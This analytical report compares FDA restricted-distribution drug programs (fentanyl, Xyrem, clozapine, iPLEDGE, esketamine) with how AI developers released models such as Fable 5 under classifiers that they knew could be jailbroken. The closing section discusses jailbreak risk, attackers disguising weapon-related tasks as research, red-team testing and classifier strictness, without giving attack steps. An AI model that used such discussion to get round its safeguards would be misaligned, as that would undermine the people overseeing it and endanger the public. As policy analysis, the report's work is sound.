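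For several years the companies' main evidence was a set of surveys. The companies and the FDA had agreed that 65 percent correct answers would count as adequate understanding of a safety message. At 12 months, 87 percent of prescribers knew that the drug was unsafe for patients without tolerance, but at 24 months only 59 percent correctly identified its approved use.

The surveys may also have made the program look better than it was. The companies paid prescribers $125 to take part and closed each survey after about 300 responses. Over five years, 5.8 percent of the prescribers they contacted responded in time, and nobody checked whether those who responded differed from the rest.

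Prescription records showed a very different result. The FDA asked for an analysis of insurance claims after three years, and the companies supplied it a year later, in December 2015. Of 25,322 patients who received fast-acting fentanyl, 12,916 (51 percent) had no record of enough opioids in the preceding week to make them tolerant. The HHS Office of Inspector General gives 42 percent for the same assessment. A year after the companies' analysis, the figures for individual products ranged from 34.6 to 55.4 percent. Claims data omit opioids bought with cash, so the true shares were probably somewhat lower, but missing records are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

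The program had a procedure for investigating doctors who broke the rules and, if necessary, removing them. The FDA had asked the companies to use it to track prescriptions to patients without tolerance. The companies relied on sources such as call-center reports. From the 24-month assessment onward, they reported finding no such prescriptions, even though their own claims analysis had found thousands of these patients. Rollman and colleagues found no report of any doctor being removed.

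More training would probably not have helped much. In the survey at 48 months, about a third of prescribers said they gave fast-acting fentanyl to tolerant patients with chronic pain unrelated to cancer. Some explained that other drugs had failed or that fentanyl worked quickly. Such prescribing outside the approved use (*off-label*) is legal in the United States, and many of these doctors seem to have chosen it deliberately. Scott Gottlieb, then head of the FDA, acknowledged in March 2019 that there might be "a disconnect between prescriber knowledge and prescriber behavior".

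### What enrollment did change

The claims analysis shows that the program missed its goal, but it does not show that enrollment had no effect, because it did not compare prescribing before and after the program began. Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program*, made that comparison with Medicare prescriptions from 2010 to 2014. One of them worked at the FDA. They used an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and measures how far prescribing departs from it. In simplified form,

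P(t) = a + b × t + c × A(t) + d × A(t) × (t − t₀) + error

where P is the number of fast-acting fentanyl prescriptions per 100,000 people in month t, and t₀ is March 2012, when the program took full effect. A is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. The term c measures any sudden jump or drop at the start of the program, and d measures any change in the slope afterward.

Fentanyl prescribing dropped by 26.7 percent when the program started, while opioid prescribing as a whole did not change. The monthly trend in fentanyl prescribing then reversed, from a 1 percent fall to a 2 percent rise, and by mid-2013 it was nearly back to its old level.

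The program had a longer-lasting effect on prescribing to patients without known opioid tolerance. Before it began, about 30 percent of first fentanyl prescriptions went to these patients. That share fell by more than a fifth when the program started and kept falling through 2014. The 30 percent is not comparable with the companies' 51 percent, because Fleischman and colleagues counted patients as tolerant if their average dose was high enough over any of several periods of up to 90 days, while the companies required a full week of sufficient doses immediately before the prescription.

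However, the initial drop was about as large for patients with cancer (26.9 percent) as for those without (27.0 percent). The program therefore discouraged FDA-approved use as much as off-label use. Over the five years, 72 percent of the prescriptions went to patients with no cancer diagnosis in the year of the prescription.

*Assessment of Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing of Opioid Analgesics Requiring Prior Opioid Tolerance* (Jeffery, Chaisson and colleagues, 2020) also suggests some improvement. It examined insurance claims from 2007 to 2016 for opioids that only opioid-tolerant patients should take.

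| Drug | New courses of treatment | Started with evidence of tolerance | Change, 2007–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-acting fentanyl | 2,440 | 64% | +18.4 points |
| High-dose extended-release oxycodone | 43,559 | 84% | +12.2 points |
| Fentanyl patches | 101,676 | 31% | +3.5 points |

Evidence of tolerance rose most for fast-acting fentanyl, the only drug of the three with mandatory enrollment. But it rose nearly as much for oxycodone, for which training was voluntary. The estimate for fast-acting fentanyl is also imprecise because few patients took it. Oxycodone had the best overall record, so the type of program cannot explain most of the differences between the drugs.

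The strict program covered few of the fentanyl courses that began without evidence of tolerance. For every such course of fast-acting fentanyl, there were about 80 of fentanyl patches, which came under the voluntary program even though they can also dangerously slow breathing in patients without tolerance. Only 14 percent of patients aged 75 and over who started a patch had evidence of tolerance.

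None of this shows whether either program reduced abuse. In 2017 the FDA reported that abuse of fast-acting fentanyl, relative to the number of prescriptions, had risen since enrollment began, but it later realized that the underlying figures were inflated. The evidence on deaths is also weak. The companies' 48-month assessment listed 291 deaths associated with these drugs, of which 3.9 percent were confirmed to involve off-label use. The auditors reported that up to 57 percent may have involved it, but in almost all of those cases nobody had recorded why the patient was taking the drug.

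### Insys and the return of fentanyl prescribing

The rise in fentanyl prescribing after the first year coincided with rapid growth in sales of Subsys, a fentanyl spray made by Insys Therapeutics. Subsys became the most prescribed drug in the program. Fewer doctors prescribed fast-acting fentanyl than before enrollment began, so those who remained each wrote more prescriptions.

In May 2019 a federal jury convicted the founder of Insys and four executives of racketeering conspiracy for bribing medical practitioners to prescribe Subsys off-label. Insys also reportedly helped prescribers and patients through the enrollment requirements, and Fleischman and colleagues think its sales efforts may have weakened the program's effect. Their study cannot show how much of the rebound the bribery caused, but the case shows a basic weakness in the program's design. Enrollment checked whether a doctor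 had completed the training and the forms, which a doctor taking bribes could still do.

The companies also pooled their data across all the drugs in the program, which reduced paperwork but could hide a problem with any one of them. Even after reviewing five years of assessments, the FDA could not tell whether a particular product accounted for the off-label prescribing. It then asked for separate reports on each drug. In 2020, the auditors recommended that the FDA office that monitors drug advertising share what it knew about companies' marketing with the staff reviewing these programs.

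### Companies assessing their own programs

The FDA depended on manufacturers to collect and analyze the evidence on programs that restricted their own sales. The HHS Office of Inspector General warned about the results of this arrangement in *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2013), which examined company assessments of 49 REMS programs for all kinds of drugs. Twenty-three of the assessments lacked information that the FDA had requested, and the agency's reviewers recommended telling the company so in only six of those cases.

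The FDA had concluded that seven of the 49 programs met all their goals and 21 did not. It could not tell whether most of the others had. Only one of the 19 programs with elements to assure safe use met all its goals. The auditors also looked at 11 programs in which reviewers had earlier found a total of 22 deficiencies. Nineteen of those deficiencies remained at the next assessment.

These figures do not measure how many programs failed to prevent harm, because many goals concerned whether patients and doctors knew about a risk, and some assessments came too early to reveal much. The FDA replied that measuring the effect of such programs would always be difficult, and that it had spent the first years setting them up. But in June 2012 it had published a paper on the weaknesses of company surveys, including small and unrepresentative samples. It then accepted surveys as the main evidence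 on fentanyl for three more years. G. Caleb Alexander, a co-author of the Rollman study, said in a press release carried by Medical Xpress (2019) that the FDA and the manufacturers had "overly relied on surveys".

Slow reviews added to the delay. The FDA took more than a year to tell the makers of extended-release opioids that the methods in their 2015 assessment were inadequate. Five weeks later, in September 2016, the companies submitted their next assessment, using much the same methods. The FDA had not finished reviewing that one when they submitted another in June 2017. The companies could not act on the FDA's criticisms until the assessment after that, when the program was six years old.

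In the fentanyl program, the FDA reviewed the assessments more promptly, but it responded to each one mainly by asking for better data. In December 2017, two years after receiving the claims analysis, it told the companies that the program was not meeting its overall goal. It consulted its advisers in August 2018 and announced major changes in March 2019. Demanding good evidence makes sense when deciding whether a condition works well enough to lift, but waiting for better data leaves patients at risk when the existing evidence suggests that thousands of them are receiving a drug that could stop their breathing.

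### Penalties that did not fit the failure

The FDA could fine a company without taking its drug off the market. The limit was $250,000 for each violation of a REMS and $1 million in a single proceeding, rising to $10 million if the violations continued. Even $10 million is small compared with the $1.35 billion that OxyContin earned in 2001. The agency could also declare a drug misbranded, which makes it illegal to ship, but that would take the drug away from patients who were using it properly.

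These penalties applied only if a company failed to carry out the program, so a company that carried out an ineffective program faced none. As of September 2019, the FDA had found no violation of either opioid program, and it told the auditors that a program can miss its goals through no fault of the manufacturer. The agency also could not penalize a company for leaving out data that the FDA had requested but the law did not specifically require. It was lenient even when it had grounds to act, taking no enforcement action over the 10 of 49 assessments in the 2013 audit that arrived late, usually by a few weeks.

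The auditors recommended in 2013 that the FDA seek power to enforce its data requests, and in 2020 that it seek a simpler way to fine companies. They also advised the agency to consider withdrawing a drug if the drug's program kept failing after several revisions. Neither opioid program led to a withdrawal.

### The revised programs

The 2019 changes to the fentanyl program addressed self-attestation. Under the revised rules, every outpatient prescription needs documentation that the patient is opioid-tolerant, and every outpatient enters a registry that records the drug, the dose, the type of pain and any serious harm. The FDA could therefore monitor tolerance and off-label use without waiting for a separate claims study. But the program's goals no longer include limiting the drug to "appropriate patients". The FDA explained that it had meant the program to ensure tolerance, not to stop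 off-label prescribing. The auditors worried that doctors would read the change as approval to prescribe fentanyl for other kinds of pain.

The HHS Office of Inspector General has since closed all four recommendations from its 2020 audit. In April 2024 it recorded that the one on using the fentanyl registry had been implemented, and it accepted an alternative to mandatory training. On one day in March 2025 it closed the other two, on faster reviews and on seeking more power to hold companies accountable, along with the last two from its 2013 audit. One recommendation from each audit asked the FDA to *seek* new powers, so closing those two does not mean that Congress granted any.

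The FDA now seldom relies on leaflets and letters alone. *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* reports that 59 of the 63 REMS programs in force in May 2023 had "elements to assure safe use". But this legal category is less demanding than its name suggests. The extended-release opioid program was in it from the start, even though doctors did not have to take the training.

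## Which restricted programs kept harm low, and at what cost?

Enrollment did not keep fast-acting fentanyl away from patients who lacked opioid tolerance, partly because nobody checked what doctors attested. Some other restricted programs check more, or let fewer parties handle the drug. The program most relevant to deliberate misuse covers sodium oxybate, a medical form of the party drug GHB. Reports of abuse and diversion have been rare, though most of the data come from the manufacturer. Programs aimed at side effects have had mixed results. Restrictions have also kept some patients from drugs they needed, and helped one company hold off competitors.

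### One pharmacy for sodium oxybate

GHB is a fast-acting sedative that can cause amnesia, so it endangers both recreational users and people drugged by someone who intends to assault them. US law puts it in Schedule I, the class for drugs with no accepted medical use. But its sodium salt, sodium oxybate, treats narcolepsy, a disorder that causes severe daytime sleepiness and, in some patients, sudden loss of muscle control. The FDA approved sodium oxybate in 2002 as Xyrem, with a plan for a single central pharmacy to dispense it nationwide. Jazz Pharmaceuticals later took over the drug from its developer, Orphan Medical.

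*The Xyrem® (Sodium Oxybate) Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) Program* (Strunc, Black and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps. Doctors first confirm that they have read about the drug's risks and agree to the rules. Doctor and patient then sign an enrollment form together. When a prescription arrives, the pharmacy checks the doctor's certification and license and looks for overlapping prescriptions. A pharmacist counsels the patient before the first shipment. The pharmacy then sends at most a 90-day supply directly to the patient, and an adult must sign for it. No wholesaler or local drugstore handles the drug, which removes many of the usual opportunities for theft and forged prescriptions.

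Pharmacists file a report whenever they reasonably suspect abuse, a patient loses a bottle, or a patient asks for an early refill. They must tell the prescriber about any suspicion or early refill request, and they can see all earlier reports on the same patient. They need that full history to distinguish a single spilled bottle, which is probably an accident, from a suspicious pattern of monthly spills.

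The first published figures showed very low rates of reported misuse. Wang, Swick and colleagues (2009), in *Safety overview of postmarketing and clinical experience of sodium oxybate (Xyrem)*, reviewed reports from 15 countries on about 26,000 patients treated between 2002 and March 2008. They found five reported incidents of diversion among roughly 600,000 bottles, or fewer than one per 100,000. Ten patients met the psychiatric criteria for abuse and four for dependence. The reports also included two confirmed sexual assaults using the drug and 21 patient deaths. The drug was known to have contributed to one of those deaths.

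These counts depended on people passing on what they knew, and some did not. In a warning letter to Jazz, the FDA (2011) cited 74 serious and unexpected adverse events from 2003 to 2010 that Jazz had not reported within the required 15 days. Every example in the letter was a death. The central pharmacy had the information, but Jazz had no procedure for checking that the pharmacy passed it on. According to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Jazz Pharmaceutical's Xyrem drug has adverse-events, REMS problems* (2011), Jazz blamed Express Scripts, its exclusive distributor. The FDA held Jazz responsible, and had already cited it for similar failures in 2007.

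Some of the missing reports dated from before the 2007 inspection, so Wang and colleagues probably undercounted deaths. The letter does not show that the drug caused those deaths, and it does not mention unreported diversion. But it shows a weakness of central distribution: one pharmacy could see nearly every problem with the drug, so a reporting failure there could hide problems from everyone else.

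The pharmacy also did little to control what doctors prescribed the drug for. An FDA (2012) review of deaths among Xyrem patients found that many were taking it for unapproved uses such as fibromyalgia, insomnia or migraine, and that some had prescriptions above the maximum dose. Many of the reports were too incomplete to establish the cause of death. In 2007 the US Department of Justice alleged that a psychiatrist, with the approval of Orphan's sales staff, had promoted Xyrem for unapproved uses and advised doctors on hiding such prescriptions from insurers. The central pharmacy filled these prescriptions, so a doctor could complete every required step and still prescribe badly, as with Insys and fentanyl.

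### What the pharmacy found later

Strunc and colleagues analyzed a later period of the program, the year ending in December 2017. The pharmacy sent 375,173 bottles to 17,037 patients, and 26 bottles disappeared in delivery. No patient received the drug under two names or from overlapping prescriptions. The pharmacy reported 396 cases of suspected abuse, misuse or diversion to doctors, who usually let the next shipment go ahead.

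| Suspected problem | Cases | Doctor approved shipment | Doctor refused shipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse | 31 | 12 | 13 |
| Misuse | 343 | 264 | 17 |
| Diversion, including reported theft | 22 | 15 | 2 |

In the remaining cases, the pharmacy mostly left a message or discussed the event with the doctor or office staff. Approval was not necessarily careless, because "misuse" here includes mistakes, and a patient who reports a theft may be a victim of one. But the pharmacy removed no patients for noncompliance that year, so the program worked more by alerting doctors than by ending patients' access.

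The 22 suspected diversions amount to about six per 100,000 bottles, seven times the rate in the 2009 review. Both rates are low, and diversion may not have risen, because the later figure counts suspicions that pharmacists recorded, while the earlier one counts incidents that someone chose to report.

Jazz paid for the later study and had employed most of its authors. The survey of doctors' knowledge was also weak, since only 121 doctors, 2 percent of those invited, completed it. Even among them, 24 percent wrongly thought the drug was approved for insomnia.

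Independent evidence on abuse is scarce. One FDA review examined 41 serious cases from 2011 to 2020, all reported by Jazz, in which patients accidentally took their second nightly dose too soon. Another FDA review, of patients under 18, found no deaths directly associated with the drug. Both reviews studied safety in patients and did not measure how much of the drug reached other people.

People who want GHB can also buy it illegally, so they may have little reason to deceive a doctor and a pharmacist to get Xyrem. The low figures suggest that the medical supply adds little to GHB abuse, but they do not show that the program reduced GHB abuse overall, or that it would work as well for a drug that misusers could get nowhere else.

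### Blood tests and pregnancy tests

Several of the strictest programs were designed to protect patients from side effects rather than to prevent misuse. A patient taking an antipsychotic gains nothing by evading a blood test meant to save their life. These programs therefore show how well a check can work when most people cooperate with it.

Clozapine treats schizophrenia in patients whom other drugs have not helped. It can also cause agranulocytosis, a severe loss of the white blood cells that fight infection. After the FDA approved clozapine in 1989, US pharmacies could dispense it only if a patient had a recent blood test, a rule often summarized as "no blood, no drug". Regular tests can show a falling white cell count early enough for a doctor to stop treatment.

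In 1998 Honigfeld and colleagues reviewed five years of data from the manufacturer's registry. Agranulocytosis developed in 0.38 percent of more than 99,000 patients, according to the medical review *Clozapine-induced agranulocytosis*, compared with 0.8 percent in an earlier US study. At the earlier rate, there would have been about 790 cases instead of about 380. The registry may well account for some of the difference. But a later analysis of 36 studies from various countries found 0.4 percent, close to the registry's rate, and a study in China found 0.21 percent. Because rates vary so much between studies, it is hard to say how many cases the American rule prevented.

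Deaths matter more than cases, because white-cell counts are meant to catch agranulocytosis before it kills. *Clozapine-associated adverse drug reactions in 38,349 psychiatric inpatients* used hospital surveillance data from 1993 to 2016 rather than a company registry. Of the 41 patients who developed agranulocytosis, two died. Three other patients died from bowel paralysis to which clozapine had contributed, which a white-cell count cannot detect.

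Isotretinoin, a treatment for severe acne, can cause serious birth defects. Manufacturers had tried several prevention programs before the FDA asked for a stricter one, iPLEDGE, which began in 2006. *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* notes that the few earlier programs as strict as iPLEDGE, including those for thalidomide and clozapine, covered drugs with far fewer users.

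Under iPLEDGE, every patient, prescriber, pharmacy and wholesaler registers in one database. A woman who could become pregnant needs two negative pregnancy tests before she starts the drug, and another every month. She must also use two forms of contraception or commit to abstinence. Each month the doctor enters the test result, and the doctor and patient must separately give matching answers about which contraceptives she is using.

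Pregnancies continued despite the program. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* (2025) reports more than 4,600 between 2006 and 2017. The annual rate peaked at 0.65 percent in the program's first year and then settled between 0.3 and 0.5 percent.

Researchers disagree about whether iPLEDGE improved on its predecessor, SMART. The 2025 paper says iPLEDGE did not significantly reduce fetal exposure. But *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* reports that a study of patients at Kaiser Permanente, a large health provider in California, found a significant fall. That study covered 9,912 courses of treatment but only 29 exposed pregnancies across both periods, so a few cases could have changed the result.

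Canada's prevention program is voluntary. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* reports that among 59,271 female patients in four provinces, between 0.31 and 0.62 percent became pregnant during treatment, depending on how researchers defined pregnancy. That is close to the American rate under the far stricter iPLEDGE program. The comparison makes a large benefit from iPLEDGE doubtful, but it does not prove that the program achieved nothing, because the two countries counted pregnancies differently and the American figure includes only reported pregnancies.

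The difference between clozapine and isotretinoin probably has a lot to do with what each test detects. A falling blood count is an early enough warning that stopping the drug can still prevent the worst outcome. A positive pregnancy test during treatment means the fetus has already been exposed. Preventing exposure depends on contraception, which patients use at home, so iPLEDGE has to rely on what they report.

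### A drug that came back and a drug that never goes home

Restrictions can also allow a drug withdrawn for safety reasons to return to the market. The makers of natalizumab, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, withdrew it in 2005 after some patients developed a rare and dangerous brain infection. It returned in 2006 under a mandatory registry. Doctors interviewed for *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* said they submit a form about every six months, reporting whether the patient has tested positive for the virus that causes the infection and whether the patient has taken steroids or other drugs that weaken the immune system. The registry makes doctors check regularly for patients at higher risk, though it can't prevent the infection.

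Esketamine (Spravato), a nasal spray for depression, is closer to the problem of misuse because it is a form of ketamine, which people also take as a party drug. According to *Ketamine in psychiatry* (2026), patients may take it only at a certified clinic. A health worker supervises the dose and watches the patient for two hours. Patients never take the spray home, so they cannot easily save up doses, sell them or give them away.

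*Pharmacovigilance of esketamine nasal spray*, an analysis of the FDA's adverse event database, found no formal reports of abuse, though patients did report euphoria and dissociation. This is weak evidence either way, because such databases miss many cases and both effects can occur in patients who take the drug as directed. *Esketamine for treatment resistant depression* argued that requiring such a program showed that the FDA had approved the drug without knowing its potential harms. Restrictions are a poor replacement for missing safety studies, but supervised dosing limits diversion even if nobody knows how much would otherwise occur.

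### What the stronger programs have in common

The stronger programs run a check each time a patient receives the drug, but a repeated check is not enough if it doesn't test for the danger. *Decision to waive the requirement for a single, shared system REMS* (Sharp, 2017), an FDA memorandum on sodium oxybate, describes a "switch" that looks up several databases before a pharmacist may dispense. The fentanyl program used a switch to confirm that the doctor and pharmacy were active members and that the patient was still enrolled, but it did not confirm that the patient was opioid-tolerant. Clozapine pharmacists had to see a blood count, which measured the danger directly. Trusted access to AI models also relies on enrollment, which establishes who users are but not what they will do.

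Few places supply these drugs, which also helps. Only one pharmacy dispensed Xyrem, and only certified clinics give esketamine. Staff at each of those places can refuse to supply the drug without waiting years for a regulator to remove it from sale. Xyrem pharmacists could refuse early refills but usually left the decision to doctors, who approved 873 of 1,155 requests in 2017.

Each program also had a countable outcome, such as missing bottles, white blood cells or pregnancies, so critics could show that iPLEDGE was falling short. Nobody could judge the voluntary opioid training this way, because its goal was fewer overdose deaths nationwide. Having measures that are easy to interpret matters more than having many of them. *Pragmatic applications of implementation science frameworks to regulatory science* counted 71 items in the assessment plan for generic sodium oxybate and 22 in the one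 for clozapine, but clozapine's blood count is easier to interpret than most measures of suspected abuse.

Hardly any of this evidence comes from studies with a control group. Apart from the before-and-after study in California, researchers mostly report what happened under a program without estimating what would have happened otherwise. Most of the sodium oxybate data came from the company that sold the drug.

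The programs are also small. The Xyrem pharmacy made 146,426 shipments in a year, about one for every thousand opioid prescriptions written in the United States in 2019, and about 70 percent of its prescribers had no more than three patients on the drug. Pharmacists can investigate every lost bottle at that scale. That would be much harder with tens of millions of patients. Isotretinoin, which had far more users than thalidomide or clozapine, also has the least convincing results.

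### What restrictions cost patients

In *Patient and Caregiver Experiences With and Perceptions of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation* (2022), Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues interviewed 63 people about the programs for sodium oxybate, natalizumab and two other drugs. Some found the programs reassuring. Many struggled to get their medicine, found the educational material hard to understand, or worried about who could see their data. Interviews like these cannot measure how many patients gave up on treatment. Esketamine requires two hours of observation, which takes a lot of staff time, and people in rural areas may have no certified clinic nearby.

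Losing access to clozapine can be fatal, because the drug also reduces suicidal behavior. *Relaxation of Japan's clozapine monitoring system is urgently needed* (de Leon, Kikuchi and Yasui‐Furukori, 2026) estimates that 10,000 additional prescriptions in Japan might prevent up to 400 suicides while causing one death from agranulocytosis. The 400 is an upper limit, from researchers who are arguing for looser rules. But even if the true number were 20, strict monitoring that kept those patients off the drug would cause more deaths than it prevented.

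A check's failures can also affect some groups more than others. Black people tend to have lower white-cell counts than white people, but the normal range came from white populations. Peter Weiden, a psychiatrist quoted in Psychiatric Times' *FDA officially removes REMS requirement for clozapine*, said doctors often stopped clozapine abruptly in Black patients because they misread healthy counts. He considers this one reason Black patients receive the drug less often.

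*Differences in isotretinoin start, interruption, and early termination across race and sex* explains that a female patient's doctor must confirm her pregnancy test and counseling within seven days of the test, and she must confirm her contraception in the same seven days. Isotretinoin prescriptions fell after iPLEDGE began. Some of that decline may have been desirable, if women at high risk of pregnancy chose another treatment, but prescription data cannot separate them from patients who found the process too difficult.

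### Safety rules as a barrier to competitors

Jazz's position on the single pharmacy changed with its commercial interests. In August 2009 the company asked the FDA to let several pharmacies dispense Xyrem, saying the existing arrangement "imposes numerous impediments to patient access". It dropped the request early in 2011. By then, Roxane Laboratories had applied to sell a generic version, and Jazz had listed patents covering its restricted distribution program. In 2013 Jazz told investors that changes to the program might weaken the protection those patents gave it against generics.

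The FDA had come to agree with Jazz's original view and in December 2013 ordered the company to remove the single-pharmacy rule. Jazz appealed, now arguing that the change would put patients at risk. In February 2015 the agency gave in and approved the rule, mainly because the dispute was taking so much staff time. The Pink Sheet's *Xyrem REMS Grudgingly Approved; FDA Worries About Blocked Generics* reported the agency's concern about competition.

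Jazz gained further leverage from a legal requirement that generic manufacturers normally share one safety program with the brand-name company, because the two must first agree on how to run it. Talks with Jazz stalled over voting rights, among other things, and Sharp notes that the FDA had no effective way to force an agreement. In January 2017 the agency waived the requirement and allowed generic makers to run a separate program with several mail-order pharmacies. Before dispensing, each pharmacy has to check with the Xyrem program for overlapping prescriptions and for anyone removed over suspected abuse. The FDA expected this arrangement to be as safe as using a single pharmacy.

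By then, six and a half years had passed since Roxane's application, though patent lawsuits were also under way, so the safety program cannot account for the whole delay. A trade group for generic drug makers estimated that brand-name companies' use of such programs against competitors cost $5.4 billion a year in lost savings. The group had an interest in a high figure, but the Xyrem case supports its basic complaint. A company that runs the safeguard on its own product can have commercial reasons to keep a restriction that safety no longer requires.

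### How the FDA lifted the clozapine program

The FDA kept restrictions on clozapine for about 35 years. To decide whether they were still necessary, it asked whether the risk had changed since 1989, whether health workers now understood it better, and how often they tested patients' blood. It drew on published research, adverse event reports and new studies with outside partners, including the Department of Veterans Affairs. Together the studies covered 20 years of data from different health systems.

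The FDA (2025) concluded that the danger is greatest in the first months of treatment and never falls to zero. But medical practice had changed, because doctors now knew much more about the risk and training on clozapine was more widespread. In November 2024 the agency's advisers generally agreed that blood tests should continue, but that doctors no longer needed to report the results to a central program. At the same meeting, patients and caregivers said the program sometimes kept them from getting the drug.

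On February 24, 2025, the FDA stopped expecting doctors, pharmacies and patients to take part in the clozapine program, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It formally removed the program on June 13. The label still carries a boxed warning and a testing schedule, but pharmacists can now dispense the drug without seeing a test result.

The decision relies on doctors continuing to test because they and their patients both want to avoid an infection. That reasoning would be much weaker for sodium oxybate, because some of the people a check is meant to stop would want it removed.

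## On what terms have developers released AI models they knew could be jailbroken?

AI developers have mostly chosen their own release conditions, whereas the FDA decides which conditions a restricted drug needs, even when the manufacturer runs the program. Since 2025, developers have blocked many harmless requests to avoid missing harmful ones, given vetted users a less restricted version of the same model, kept records of what customers ask, weakened a model's hacking skills before publishing it, and held models back.

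Developers have released such models knowing that their safeguards would sometimes fail. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible. It aimed to make the remaining ones so slow and expensive to develop that it could detect them before anyone used them widely.

### From narrow filters to a withheld model

In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, alongside its model Claude Opus 4, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. Anthropic's classifiers at that time blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons.

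OpenAI strengthened its biology safeguards in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser and other software. These safeguards got in the way of some legitimate work, and OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges "high friction for some researchers." Trusted access in biology thus began partly as a remedy for false positives, with OpenAI offering selected institutions a less restricted service. An institution needs a service agreement with OpenAI, which also considers its biosafety and security controls.

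By April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too dangerous to release with any existing safeguard. It gave the model only to a limited group of security teams and companies that run critical software, in a program called Project Glasswing. Less than three months later, it offered the public a model of the same class, Fable 5 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic said its safeguards had improved enough in the meantime. In the month before launch, it had doubled the number of people working on them by moving staff from other teams. It also made the safeguards overcautious so that it could release the model sooner.

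### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation* (using one model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flags a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch). Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers are meant to do |
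|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted people |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that existing tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
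| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analyzing logs | Allow, apart from errors |

The high-risk category is the hardest to handle. In a penetration test, a company pays people to break into its own systems, and the testers take many of the same steps a criminal would. Anthropic notes that the two differ in who does the work and under what authorization. A classifier usually cannot determine either from the wording of a request.

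Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company initially released Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because tests showed that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic no longer trusted its old, narrow filter, because skilled attackers can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research and the new models could do more of that research themselves. In one test, they predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy better than models built specifically for work on proteins. The alternative was to delay Fable 5's release until a more precise filter was ready, which Anthropic thought would take weeks or months.

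According to Anthropic's early data, the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but a biologist could run into them in nearly every working session even if an accountant might never see them. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that researchers quickly complained. They had some reason to, since Anthropic was promoting the model's ability in drug discovery. Anthropic conceded to Fortune (2026) at launch that some harmless requests would be blocked at first. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the classifier added after the model's withdrawal in June flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

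Scores from a later pair of models show roughly how much the safeguards reduce performance. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent. Most of that gap probably comes from tasks that Fable's safeguards passed to a weaker model.

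### Did fewer false positives mean more danger?

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85 percent. It had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, with advice from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and learn basic biology, and could do more for doctors. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

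A developer can reduce false positives by making the classifier better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, which need not let more harmful requests through, or by making it less strict, so that it blocks fewer requests, both harmless and harmful. Anthropic reported a more discerning classifier and a narrower safety margin, which suggests that it did some of both. Since either method could produce the 85 percent figure, judging the effect on danger also requires the share of harmful requests that the classifier misses, measured before and after the change with people trying to get around it.

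Anthropic did not give that number. It said it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and on research that could be used for good or harm. The announcement contains no miss rate and no results from attempts to jailbreak the new version. The danger may well have stayed about the same, because many of the questions the original filter blocked, such as those about blood tests, are of little use to someone building a weapon. But outsiders have to take this on trust. When the FDA ended the clozapine program, it drew on 20 years of patient data and first consulted its advisers in public.

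Anthropic changed the cyber safeguards in September. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that they intervened about 60 percent less often per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Part of the drop came from Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. The safeguards still redirected requests for penetration testing and exploit writing to weaker models. Anthropic offered more evidence of safety for this change than for the one in biology. Two outside organizations tested the cyber safeguards, Gray Swan ran automated attacks, and Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. These results do not rule out a jailbreak one level lower on Anthropic's severity scale.

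### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic made versions of its model with fewer safeguards for professionals whose work the classifiers blocked. On the day it launched Fable 5, it gave Project Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted. It also planned a version for biologists that lifted the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept the cyber ones. Lifting safeguards only in a user's own field limits the damage if a vetted user is dishonest or loses control of an account. For example, a biologist's account would be of little use to a hacker because the cyber safeguards would still apply.

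Most of the burden falls on professionals outside these programs. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September to only a set of US organizations, and said it was working with the US government to add others in the US and abroad. Biologists waited longer than security teams. Anthropic enrolled the first participants in its biology program around the end of August, almost three months after launch, and told other researchers in biology and chemistry that they would be limited to its weaker Opus models for the time being.

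Access has since become more systematic. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can apply to a Cyber Verification Program and researchers to a Life Sciences Verification Program. Ordinary customers get Claude Fable 5.2, whose safeguards still pass many cyber and biology requests to weaker models.

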